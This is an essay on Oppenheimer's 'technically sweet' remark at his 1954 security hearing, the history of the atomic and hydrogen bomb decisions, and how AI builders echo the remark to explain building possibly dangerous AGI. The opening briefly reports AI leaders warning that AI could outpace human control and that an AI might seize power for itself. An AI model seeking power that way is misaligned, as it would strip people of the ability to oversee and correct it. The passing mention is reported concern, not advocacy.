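# Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark and its use to justify building advanced AI

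## The remark, the hearing and four ways of using it

The American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" in April 1954, while a government board was deciding whether he could keep his access to nuclear secrets. When a design is technically sweet, he told the board, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was speaking of the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed in 1949 and accepted by 1951. People who build artificial intelligence, among them the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have since quoted, echoed or paraphrased him when asked why they would build something they believe may be dangerous.

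The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several leading companies say they aim to build it, and some of its builders say openly that it could be catastrophic. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, report that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, told world leaders that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei expects AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" before long, and considers an AI seizing power for itself a plausible disaster.

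### Oppenheimer and the two bombs

Oppenheimer (1904–1967) grew up in New York, studied at Harvard and Cambridge, and took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1927. From 1929 he taught theoretical physics at both Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology. He says in an account of his life, reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), that his Berkeley group became the largest school of its kind in the country. During the Second World War he directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the panel of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons.

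An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, in which neutrons split heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which begins only at enormous temperatures. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, explained that a fission bomb might serve as a "match" to light a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limits the size of the explosion, the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised.

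The US broadcaster VOA puts the Hiroshima explosion at the equivalent of 13,000 tons of TNT. The United States set off the first full-scale hydrogen device in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952. It released the equivalent of 10.4 million tons, 800 times as much. The device weighed 82 tons and was no use as a weapon, but it vaporised the island it stood on and left a crater 6,300 feet across (Fabry, 2015, *What the First H-Bomb Test Looked Like*).

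In 1949 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, which its proponents called the Super. That October, soon after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, the GAC advised against an all-out effort to develop the Super. Truman decided against its advice in January 1950. In 1951 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that made the weapon practicable. Oppenheimer was describing this Teller–Ulam design when he used the word "sweet".

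### The hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the AEC, though he still held a clearance for its most secret material. That November William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut him off from secret information within a month. Shortly before Christmas the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told Oppenheimer he could either end his contract quietly or contest the suspension of his clearance before a board. He had a day to decide, and he chose to contest it.

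Nichols set out the charges in a letter. Most of them concerned Communist ties in the 1930s and early 1940s. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer's brother, his wife and a former fiancée had been members of the Communist Party, and that Oppenheimer had reportedly given the party $150 a month until April 1942. Another charge concerned an episode in early 1943, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer of a man who could pass atomic research to the Russians. Oppenheimer rejected the idea, but he waited months before telling security officers, and then gave them a partly false story.

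The last item in the letter differed from the others. In it, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had helped persuade other scientists not to work on it, and that this opposition had slowed its development. Without that allegation, a board concerned with loyalty and secrecy would have had little reason to ask Oppenheimer why he had changed his mind about the bomb.

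The board's members were Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. They heard forty witnesses, including Oppenheimer, between 12 April and 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer was at a disadvantage. The FBI tapped his telephone and reported to Strauss on his dealings with his lawyers, and Polenberg shows that Strauss gave this information to Roger Robb, the attorney who presented the case against Oppenheimer. Four times, Oppenheimer's lawyers had to leave the room because they lacked security clearance.

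On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Gray and Morgan called him a loyal citizen, but listed his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among their four reasons for refusing him. Evans dissented, arguing that the AEC had known most of the damaging facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The AEC's commissioners then voted four to one against him on 29 June. In their opinion, Strauss and two colleagues set aside his advice on the hydrogen bomb and based their decision on "fundamental defects" of character and his Communist associations. Officially, then, he did not lose his clearance for opposing the weapon, although many people at the time thought he had. The US Secretary of Energy voided the decision in 2022.

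The remark might easily have stayed secret, because Gray had promised the witnesses confidentiality. But in mid-June the AEC published the 992-page transcript over the objection of one commissioner. The published text contains errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* gives an example in which Oppenheimer doubts that one can make "an anomalous rise twice", when he had apparently said "an omelet". "Sweet" is much less likely to be a mishearing, since he used the word about the hydrogen bomb on two different days.

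### Four uses of the remark

Oppenheimer's sentence is easy to borrow partly because of its grammar. He said "you", which can mean the speaker, scientists as a class, or anybody. He also described an episode from 1951 in the present tense, so it sounds like a general law. This has let later speakers use the sentence in several ways, four of which matter for judging what AI developers mean by it.

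In a **confession**, the speaker admits to being drawn to the work because it was beautiful, knows that this was a poor reason, and does not defend it.

People who use the remark as a **warning** apply it to others. They mean that scientists behave this way and will do so again, so somebody should argue about what to do with a technology before it exists.

An **excuse** lessens the speaker's blame, typically by claiming that anyone would have done the same or that the technology was coming whatever any person or group decided. The second claim, inevitability, often accompanies the remark, but Oppenheimer's sentence does not contain it, since a person can be attracted to a sweet design and still be free to refuse it.

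An **endorsement** presents going ahead as a good trait or policy. It treats curiosity that is stronger than caution as desirable in a scientist or a company.

To tell these uses apart, it helps to ask whether the speaker is talking about themselves or others, whether they are talking about the past or the future, and whether their conduct changes afterwards.

| Use | Who it is about | Past or future | Conduct afterwards |
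|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | The speaker | Past | Changes: the speaker stops, or no longer accepts the old motive as a reason to go on |
| Warning | Others, sometimes with the speaker among them | Future | Changes, or already fits the warning: the speaker presses for rules, delay or public debate |
| Excuse | People in general, standing in for the speaker | Past, or work already under way | Stays the same |
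| Endorsement | The speaker and like-minded colleagues, with approval | Future | Stays the same, or the work speeds up |

The same sentence can be a confession, a warning, an excuse or an endorsement, depending on who says it and for what purpose. Suppose the sentence is "When a design is that beautiful, you build it and worry afterwards." It is a confession when an engineer who has resigned from a laboratory says it to an interviewer who asks how she could have worked there. It is a warning when she repeats it a month later to a committee of lawmakers, urging them to set limits before the next system goes into training. It is an excuse when the head of the laboratory, already training the successor to a product he called dangerous last year, says it to a reporter who reminds him of that remark. It is an endorsement when his head of recruitment puts it on a slide for new graduates to describe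 the kind of person the company wants.

Conduct deserves the most weight of the three, because a speaker can choose a pronoun or a tense without giving anything up. But it is an imperfect guide. Someone who has retired has little conduct left to change, and someone who resigns may do so for money or over a quarrel. A change may also come years after the statement, so that what looked like an excuse turns out to have been the start of a confession. People also mix the uses, sometimes within one interview, so it is safer to apply the label to a particular statement than to the person who made it.

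### Justification and excuse

"Excuse" has a narrower meaning here than it often has in conversation. A justification is a reason why an act was right. To excuse an act is to grant that it was wrong, or at least regrettable, but give a reason to blame the person less. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, while one who speeds because the accelerator has jammed has an excuse.

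Both justification and excuse came up at the hearing, on matters other than the hydrogen bomb. Evans justified Oppenheimer's 1947 clearance by saying that the AEC "took a chance on him because of his special talents" and that he did the job well. Oppenheimer came closer to an excuse when Robb pressed him about helping to choose the Japanese targets. He answered that he had done the job he was supposed to do and had not been in a policymaking position. But when Robb asked why he had lied to a security officer about the Chevalier episode, he said, "Because I was an idiot." He neither justified the lie nor asked for leniency, so his answer is a confession in the sense defined above.

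The distinction matters for the remark because sweetness is, by itself, only a motive. Naming a motive explains an act, but the act may still be just as wrong and the person just as much to blame. To endorse the act, someone must also claim that a design's appeal is a good reason to build it even when the result may be dangerous. An excuse instead requires the claim that the appeal was too strong to resist, or that resisting would have made no difference.

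AI developers who are asked about danger often supply the missing part with another argument. One is the race argument, that they must build because a rival will build anyway and would be worse. It is offered as a justification, and whether it succeeds depends on the facts about the rival. Another is the replacement argument, that refusing is pointless because somebody else would do the same work. Some people who use it seem to mean that they did nothing wrong, others that they did wrong but it hardly mattered, and a listener often has to ask which.

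## What Oppenheimer said under oath

Oppenheimer made the remark on 13 April 1954, the second day of the hearing, while his lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him. Garrison had asked about Oppenheimer's years as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, which included its October 1949 report against an all-out effort to build the Super. The last charge in Nichols's letter was based on that report, so Oppenheimer had to explain why he gave the advice and why his view had changed.

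### The testimony of 13 April

Oppenheimer first told the board why the committee had objected to the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it but, he said, "we did not like the weapon". They believed that hydrogen bombs would leave the United States worse off even if it had them first, because it was more vulnerable to them than the Soviet Union was and less likely to start using them.

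He then considered whether the committee would have written the same report if it had known in 1949 what its members knew by early 1951, when Teller and Ulam had found their design. He said it was not very meaningful for him to speculate about this, but that in his judgment people who see something "technically sweet" "go ahead and do it" and start arguing "only after" it has worked. He gave the atomic bomb as an example, saying he did not think anybody had opposed making it and that the debates had been about what to do with it afterwards. He could not very well imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known of the later design. He added that other members might disagree and that the board could ask them.

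Oppenheimer made the remark to support a guess about what a committee would have written. The guess is hard to reconcile with what he had said shortly before. If the members objected because they disliked the weapon, an easier way of making it should not have weakened their objection, and might have alarmed them more. One possible explanation, which the remark roughly implies, is that scientists who see a beautiful design stop asking whether they like its purpose.

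Later the same day Oppenheimer gave a different answer. He said that if the committee had had the technical insight he had by then, it would have thought it "almost hopeless to keep this resource out of the enemy hands", and "we should have recommended that we go ahead full steam". This is a form of the race argument. Presumably he meant that Soviet physicists could reach the same design as American ones, so American restraint would not have prevented the weapon from being built.

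Oppenheimer gave the board two explanations on the same day, the Soviet threat and the attraction of the design, but only the second appears in his famous "technically sweet" remark.

### The four parts of the remark

The wording of Oppenheimer's testimony is fairly certain. The AEC cut classified passages from the transcript it published in 1954, and the Department of Energy released the full text in 2014 as *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. On a first look, the Federation of American Scientists doubted that the restored passages would much change earlier accounts.

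A speaker who borrows the remark can keep some of its parts and drop others, so it helps to give them names.

| Part | Oppenheimer's words | What he claims |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge | "it is my judgment in these things" | This is his opinion, from experience |
| Going ahead | "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" | A beautiful, workable design is enough to set people building |
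| Arguing later | "you argue about what to do about it", but only after "your technical success" | Debate starts once the thing works, and concerns what to do next |
| The atomic bomb | "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb" | The pattern has a real instance |

Some quotations omit Oppenheimer's hedge, "it is my judgment in these things that". The historian of science Steven Shapin, writing in the London Review of Books, begins his quotation at "When you see", with a capital letter. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, starts at the same word. Omitting the hedge makes the remark sound even more like a general law, when Oppenheimer was giving his own opinion after twelve years of work on nuclear weapons and advice about them. "These things" most naturally refers to decisions about weapons, which he had been discussing at length. He did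 not mention any other kind of research.

In Oppenheimer's account, people go ahead once somebody *sees* a design. The 1949 committee knew what a hydrogen bomb was for, but it had in mind only "a single design which was in its essence frozen", and he conceded that it had not thought hard about other designs. Teller had wanted the weapon for years without having a technically sweet design. Then he and Ulam proposed using the X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel, which earlier designers had tried to heat. As Galison and Bernstein put it, the technical side now looked solvable, "and elegantly so", and some physicists found the bomb attractive for purely technical reasons.

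The word "technically" also limits the praise. On 16 April, Oppenheimer told Robb under cross-examination that the hydrogen bomb was "a sweet and lovely and beautiful job" from a technical point of view, but that he had always thought it a dreadful weapon.

Oppenheimer says scientists do argue, but "only" after their technical success, and then about "what to do about it". By that point "it" already exists, so the question of whether to make it never comes up.

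The atomic bomb is the only example Oppenheimer gives, and historians can use archives to check his claim that nobody opposed making it. The example also gives the remark much of its force, because his listeners knew what had happened at Hiroshima.

### Description, recommendation or regret

In context, the remark is closest to a plain description of how scientists behave. Oppenheimer used it to support his guess about the committee, and it could do so whether or not he approved of the behaviour. The remark contains no "ought", and he reported the behaviour as something that had already happened once.

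The closest Oppenheimer came to recommending anything on 13 April was to say that "we should have recommended" going ahead. "Should" is ambiguous here, because speakers of his generation often said "I should" and "we should" where most people now say "would". In the previous sentence he had said what the committee "would have concluded", so he may still have been guessing what it would have done, not judging what it ought to have done. On 16 April he was firmer, telling Gray that once he saw how to make the bomb, "one had to at least make the thing".

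Regret is harder to find in the testimony. Oppenheimer did tell Robb that he had "terrible" scruples about the deaths at Hiroshima, and he asked how anyone could fail to have qualms about the hydrogen bomb. But he rejected Robb's phrase "moral revulsion" as too strong, and preferred to speak of grave concern and anxiety. These remarks were about the weapons. In neither of the two passages about sweetness does he say that scientists were wrong to build first and argue afterwards, or that they should do otherwise next time. The 1949 advice was a case of arguing first, and he said he would not go as far as either the people who still thought it right or those who thought it wrong.

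### What the remark did for his defence

Robb's questions implied that Oppenheimer might have sympathised with the Soviet Union, because he had been eager to build an atomic bomb against Germany but reluctant to build a hydrogen bomb against the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer's remark gave the board a harmless explanation, which was that the 1949 programme was poor and the 1951 programme was excellent, and a physicist could be expected to respond to the difference.

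The remark also fitted his answer to the charge that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb. He said the delay had depended on invention. If physicists had had good ideas in 1945 and wanted to use them, the bomb might have existed by 1947 or 1948. Good ideas in 1949 would have saved "some little time". Without the ideas of 1951, he thought, the United States would still not have had the bomb in 1954. On this account, his advice and his influence over other physicists had mattered little, because until 1951 there was no good design to hold back.

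But the explanation made his moral objections seem to depend on the engineering, and Robb took advantage of this on 16 April. Oppenheimer agreed that he would have made a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war if he could have. He said that he had felt qualms even then, but had carried on because the work was exploration and not the preparation of a weapon. Robb then reminded him that in 1949 he had signed a statement that the Super "should never be produced". Oppenheimer replied that he had not written those words, and that he had meant the world would be better without hydrogen bombs. Accepting the weapon less than two years after signing that statement left him open to doubts about either his conviction or his candour.

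In the same cross-examination he gave another reason for going ahead. At Los Alamos, he said, he would have carried out any request he thought technically feasible, even one to change the shape of the bombs. On this account he acted from duty, and the design only had to be feasible. He added that running a laboratory was different from advising the government. His remark of 13 April blurs this difference, because he was using a pattern from the laboratory to guess what a committee of advisers would have said.

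Some of Oppenheimer's own testimony suggests that technical sweetness explained less than he claimed. He testified that after Truman's decision, the committee never again mentioned the moral and political issues in its reports on the hydrogen bomb or questioned the basic decision. Truman made that decision in January 1950, more than a year before there was a technically sweet design, so his instruction had already ended the committee's argument over whether to build.

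Robb also read out a letter Oppenheimer had written on 21 October 1949 to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the committee. Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the hydrogen bomb, and that "We have always known it had to be done". He feared that the country would commit itself to the bomb as the way to save itself and the peace. So he had accepted research on the bomb before he found it technically sweet, and the new design changed his mind only about the all-out effort to produce one.

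That letter deserves more weight than Oppenheimer's recollections, because his memory of autumn 1949 was plainly imperfect and he had a strong interest in how the board understood that period. On the same day, Robb produced another letter, which the chemist Glenn Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer two weeks before the 1949 meeting. Seaborg wrote that he could not bring himself to recommend against the Super. Oppenheimer had testified that he did not recall hearing Seaborg's views before the meeting, but now had to accept that he almost certainly had.

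### Gordon Gray's questions

On 16 April, Gray, the board's chairman, questioned Oppenheimer himself about the hydrogen bomb. He told Oppenheimer he wanted to know when his moral scruples had developed, and whether they should have been as important in 1942 as in 1949. Oppenheimer agreed that they should have been. He said his strong convictions about the hydrogen bomb had come when he realised that "we would tend to use any weapon we had".

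Gray asked Oppenheimer whether he made a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing to use it. He said he thought there was such a distinction, "but in fact we have not made it". By "we" he presumably meant the United States, since he had told Robb earlier, "We freely used the atomic bomb."

Gray tried to sum up Oppenheimer's position by saying that he had encouraged development until he saw that the country would use what it developed, and then said to stop. Oppenheimer replied that this was only a small part of it. In 1949 he had also hoped for a policy under which nobody would ever use such weapons, and he thought that building bigger and bigger bombs would lead away from that policy.

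A few questions later Gray suggested that Oppenheimer's worry about using the bomb must have grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer called this "the opposite of true", but then spoke only of the bomb's development. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing". You could argue that it made little technical sense, and "therefore" also that you did not want the weapon even if you could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The only remaining question was "the military, the political and the humane problem" of what to do with the bombs once the country had them.

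His "therefore" is odd as logic, because someone who would not want a weapon even if it worked has no need to show that it will not work. But it is believable as an account of how committees behave. While experts can still say that a project is doubtful, people with moral objections have allies, and nobody has to choose between the objection and a working weapon. Once the technical doubt is gone, the objectors have to rely on the moral argument alone.

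Oppenheimer seems to have meant that nobody could argue about the decision to build, as well as the technical merit of the design. He had just said that one had to make it, and he placed the humane problem after the making. He still cared about the humane problem, but it had become smaller because refusing to build was no longer a possible answer. If his "that" referred only to the design's technical merit, he was making a modest point, since experts do stop disputing whether a thing will work when somebody shows them how.

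Oppenheimer's earlier reply to Gray weakens the case for waiting until after a technical success to argue about what to do with it. Waiting is reasonable only if the success leaves the important choices open. Having a weapon leaves them open if a country decides separately whether to use it, but Oppenheimer had told Gray that the United States did not, and that it tended to use any weapon it had. In that case, the most important decision has in practice been made before the argument begins. His own example, the atomic bomb, fits this pattern. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, which left little time to argue.

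Oppenheimer was describing only a tendency. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so arguing about a weapon that already existed could still make a difference. He was hopeful himself, and had told the board on 13 April that these weapons were "going to put an end to major total wars", though he did not know whether that would happen in his lifetime. But he never explained to the board how a country that had failed to separate having a weapon from using it would learn to do so after its next technical success.

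### "An organic necessity"

Oppenheimer had explained the work on the atomic bomb differently nine years earlier, before he faced any accusations. In a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, excerpted as *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945), he went through the reasons people had given for joining the project. Many had feared that the enemy would get the weapon first, or that the war might be impossible to win without it, though these fears "wore off a little" as victory became certain. Some had joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure, "and rightly so". Others thought the world should learn what was possible and deal with it, or that a reasonable outcome was most likely in the United States. He said he believed all these reasons were true.

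He then set those reasons aside and told his colleagues that the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist," he said, "you cannot stop such a thing." He said scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it.

In his 1945 speech, Oppenheimer made a different claim from the one in his 1954 testimony, although the two are easily confused. In the speech, the scientist goes ahead because of a belief about what is valuable, and would do so whether or not the design was sweet. In the testimony, the design itself attracts the scientist, and Oppenheimer does not say that any good comes of it. The speech is also more of a justification. The museum that publishes the excerpts introduces them by saying that he did not apologise, and justified the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable.

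"Inevitable" may be too strong. "You cannot stop such a thing" could mean that nobody can prevent it, or that a scientist cannot bring himself to give it up. Oppenheimer's next sentence, about what scientists believe, favours the second meaning. Even on that reading, believing that knowledge is good does not commit anyone to making a bomb out of it. He treats finding out how the world works and handing over the power to control it as if they were a single step.

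Near the end of the speech he qualified the necessity. "We are not only scientists; we are men, too," he said, calling the bonds between scientists and their fellow men the deepest there are, stronger than those between scientists. He did not say what should happen when those bonds conflict with the necessity.

He also warned his audience that "what people say of their motives is not adequate". The warning applies to his own statements too. In 1945 he named fear of a German bomb first among the motives people gave. In 1954 he cited the atomic bomb as an example of going ahead with something "technically sweet" and did not mention the Germans.

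### How historians have read it

Historians differ over what the remark was for, partly because some connect it with the hydrogen bomb and others with Hiroshima. Galison and Bernstein connect it with the hydrogen bomb and treat it as Oppenheimer's explanation of his response to the Teller–Ulam design. They are cautious about whether that explanation is right, writing that he accepted that the bomb had to be made, "perhaps judging the idea 'sweet'". They add that others doubted he had ever committed himself to it, and report that in 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to head off the first full-scale test. His work on that panel conflicts with the remark, which seems to say that people argue about what to do only after the technical success.

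They also warn against relying too heavily on the 1954 transcript, which has encouraged people to see two fixed camps of scientists, although many changed sides more than once.

In the wider debate, they find three ideas in the claim that the hydrogen bomb "had to be built". Teller held that science by its nature pursues such possibilities and that nobody can stop it. The political version was that scientists owe the public whatever they can develop, and the government decides what to do with it. The competitive version was that either the Americans or the Soviets were bound to build the weapon once it was feasible, so the Americans had better be first.

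Oppenheimer's 1945 speech is close to Teller's view, and his comment about "enemy hands" is the competitive argument. The remark about sweetness does not fit any of the three, because it expresses an attraction rather than a duty or a prediction about rivals. Writers who want a simple story can treat that attraction as the only reason he changed his position. Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove*, for example, says he reversed his position when the new design made the project sweet "in his eyes".

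Shapin, in the London Review of Books, connects the remark with the atomic bomb and treats it as a confession. He places it within Oppenheimer's lifelong agonising, some of which was about why there had been so little agonising at the time. This reading fits the last part of the remark, where Oppenheimer says that nobody opposed making the atomic bomb, but it leaves out that he was defending his conduct over a different weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

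In *oh god what have we done*, a review of Ray Monk's biography in the London Review of Books, the historian Jackson Lears calls Oppenheimer "never openly remorseful", though thoroughly ambivalent. The testimony supports this, since Oppenheimer called the same bomb lovely and dreadful in one answer and did not see either description as a reason to withdraw the other.

*Oppenheimer*, a biography by the sociologist Thorpe (2006), offers a way to understand the part of the remark about arguing later. Thorpe compares Oppenheimer's outlook with that of Max Weber, the German sociologist who held in 1918 that science supplies facts and leaves ultimate values to others. He argues that an ethic divided this way could not cope with the problems of an atomic scientist, and that Oppenheimer absorbed more of the Cold War state's mentality than his admirers allow. The remark fits the description of a divided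 ethic well, since it separates the technical work from the argument and leaves the argument for later.

Thorpe also observes that the board took a similar line against Oppenheimer. In his reading, one of its main messages was that scientists exceed their authority when they concern themselves with the ethical consequences of their work, because in a democracy elected representatives should decide what ends to pursue. By that standard, Oppenheimer was at fault in 1949 for raising the moral question at all, before there was any technical success to argue about.

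## Whether the remark was true of the bomb projects

Oppenheimer told the board that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. This was nearly true of the scientists he had directed, but it left out a meeting he had attended. His suggestion that a technically sweet design leads people to build is less well supported, because the United States decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb more than a year before it had such a design.

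### Objections to making the atomic bomb

Lise Meitner refused to take part. She was an Austrian physicist living in exile in Stockholm, and in the winter of 1938–39 she and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out that uranium nuclei could split. In 1943 she was invited to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. According to her biographer, Ruth Lewin Sime, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!"

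Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined the project and then left it. In a 1985 essay quoted by The Independent, he recalled that his first reaction to the idea of a bomb was to try to put it out of his mind. He feared that somebody would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He went to Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first.

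In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes how that reason ceased to apply. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their own project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany's project would fail.

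Rotblat's colleagues had little chance to learn why he left. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody his reason for leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and Oppenheimer may have heard only that story.

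But Oppenheimer certainly knew about a meeting that Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, called in early 1945. Wilson described it in a 1982 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Wilson put up notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble and suggested he drop the idea. Wilson invited him to come. About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

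Oppenheimer came and, in Wilson's account, dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the United Nations was about to hold its founding conference in San Francisco. The group decided that it would be bad to organise the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible, and worse if the army kept it secret after the war. They agreed to build the bomb and demonstrate it. Wilson called this a "rationalization". The first test also came too late, three weeks after delegates signed the United Nations charter on 26 June 1945.

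None of the three tried to stop the project. Meitner declined an invitation, Rotblat left quietly, and Wilson's group decided to continue after discussing it. Galison and Bernstein conclude that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. Oppenheimer's claim holds up well if opposing the bomb means trying to prevent it, but it is false if opposition includes refusing to work on the bomb or asking whether to carry on, as Wilson's meeting should have reminded him.

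### Objections to using it

Better-known protests came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had worked on reactors and plutonium. These protests were about what to do with the bomb, and most of the protesters had helped to create it.

The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about atomic energy in 1939, and drafted the letter. In June 1945 he served on a committee, led by the physicist James Franck, that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would cost the United States the trust it needed for any agreement on international control. In July, Szilard circulated a petition, signed by seventy scientists, that asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still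 refused to surrender.

Szilard recalled that by then he knew nobody could dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists "to go on record" against it. A biographical account from Indiana University quotes the passage.

These protests were about what to do with the bomb, as Oppenheimer described. But he also said that people argue only after their technical success, and the Franck committee reported five weeks before the first test. John Simpson, a young physicist at Chicago, recalled in remarks quoted by CERN Courier that scientists there had grappled with the bomb's meaning for society "from 1944 onward". That same year, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about atomic energy before the war ended. Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and in September he and Roosevelt signed a note ruling it out. These early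 arguments had no effect on whether the project went on.

### Why so few people reconsidered

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave when he did. In conversations before and after he left, the reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, the urge to find out whether the calculations were right. People who gave this reason felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test, which is almost exactly the attitude Oppenheimer's remark describes.

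Others told Rotblat that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and that they would work for peace afterwards. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority. The majority, he wrote, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, Oppenheimer was too kind to most of the scientists when he said that people argue about what to do with their work once it has succeeded.

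Rotblat was writing forty years later, when Oppenheimer's sentence was already famous, so the sentence may have influenced his memory. But Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, gave a similar account of himself, though for a different reason. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had joined because Germany might make a bomb first, and that when Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and called this immoral.

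Feynman described making a decision for a good reason and then no longer checking whether the reason still applied. This can happen as easily on an ugly project as on a technically sweet one. Secrecy made it easier, because physicists with doubts could not easily find out that anyone shared them. Even Wilson, a division head who had been a pacifist before the war, was warned when he tried to hold a discussion.

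### The hydrogen bomb by date

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether technical sweetness determines what gets built, because a long time passed between the proposal and the good design. Most of the dates below come from Galison and Bernstein.

| Date | Event | State of the design |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | A panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advises against developing the Super | No design, but favourable prospects |
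| 30 October 1949 | The GAC advises against an all-out effort | One doubtful design |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work to go on | The same doubtful design |
| Summer 1950 | New calculations go badly | Close to hopeless |
| 9 March 1951 | Teller and Ulam report their new idea | Promising, with one important part still to come |
| 16–18 June 1951 | Scientists and officials meet at Princeton and back the idea | Sound on paper |
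| 1 November 1952 | The United States explodes its first full-scale hydrogen device | It works |

The 1945 panel's advice fits the remark poorly. The panel's members were Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, all leaders of the wartime project. In August they told the Secretary of War that the technical prospects for the Super were "quite favorable". A month later they advised against developing it, and Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with such a weapon. They did not yet have a technically sweet design, but they opposed the work even though they expected it to succeed.

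They did not hold to this for long. After talks on international control failed, Fermi urged the AEC in early 1947 to resume work, and Oppenheimer uneasily went along. The programme stayed small. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months.

### The letter to Conant and the 1949 report

The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 ended this slow period. Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, went to Washington to press for the Super, and the AEC asked the GAC for advice.

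On 21 October, a week before the committee met, Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant. He called Lawrence and Teller "promoters", was unsure that "the miserable thing" would work, and doubted that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. In the same letter, which Robb later read out, he accepted that the work had to be done. So he thought the Super was necessary while he found it technically ugly. He did not explain in the letter why it was necessary. He mentioned that Lawrence expected the Russians to build the weapon soon, but did not say that he agreed.

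Nine days later he signed the statement that the Super should never be produced. He could have reconciled the two positions by separating research from production. But when Robb asked him at the hearing whether the statement opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program." Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the exchange. Conant's influence probably explains some of the change. In 1957 Oppenheimer told an interviewer that Conant had said he just would not have the weapon, and suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

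The report of 30 October had a main text, which Oppenheimer signed as chairman, and two annexes. The committee asked for more fissionable material, atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and work on the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel to increase its power. It declined only the Super, for which no member was willing to endorse a high-priority effort.

The General Advisory Committee wrote that its reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super". This supports Oppenheimer's later claim that the poor design made it easier to object. The members also saw no experiment short of an actual test that would settle whether a given model worked. That difficulty was a reason to argue early, because anyone who waited for a technical success would already have the bomb.

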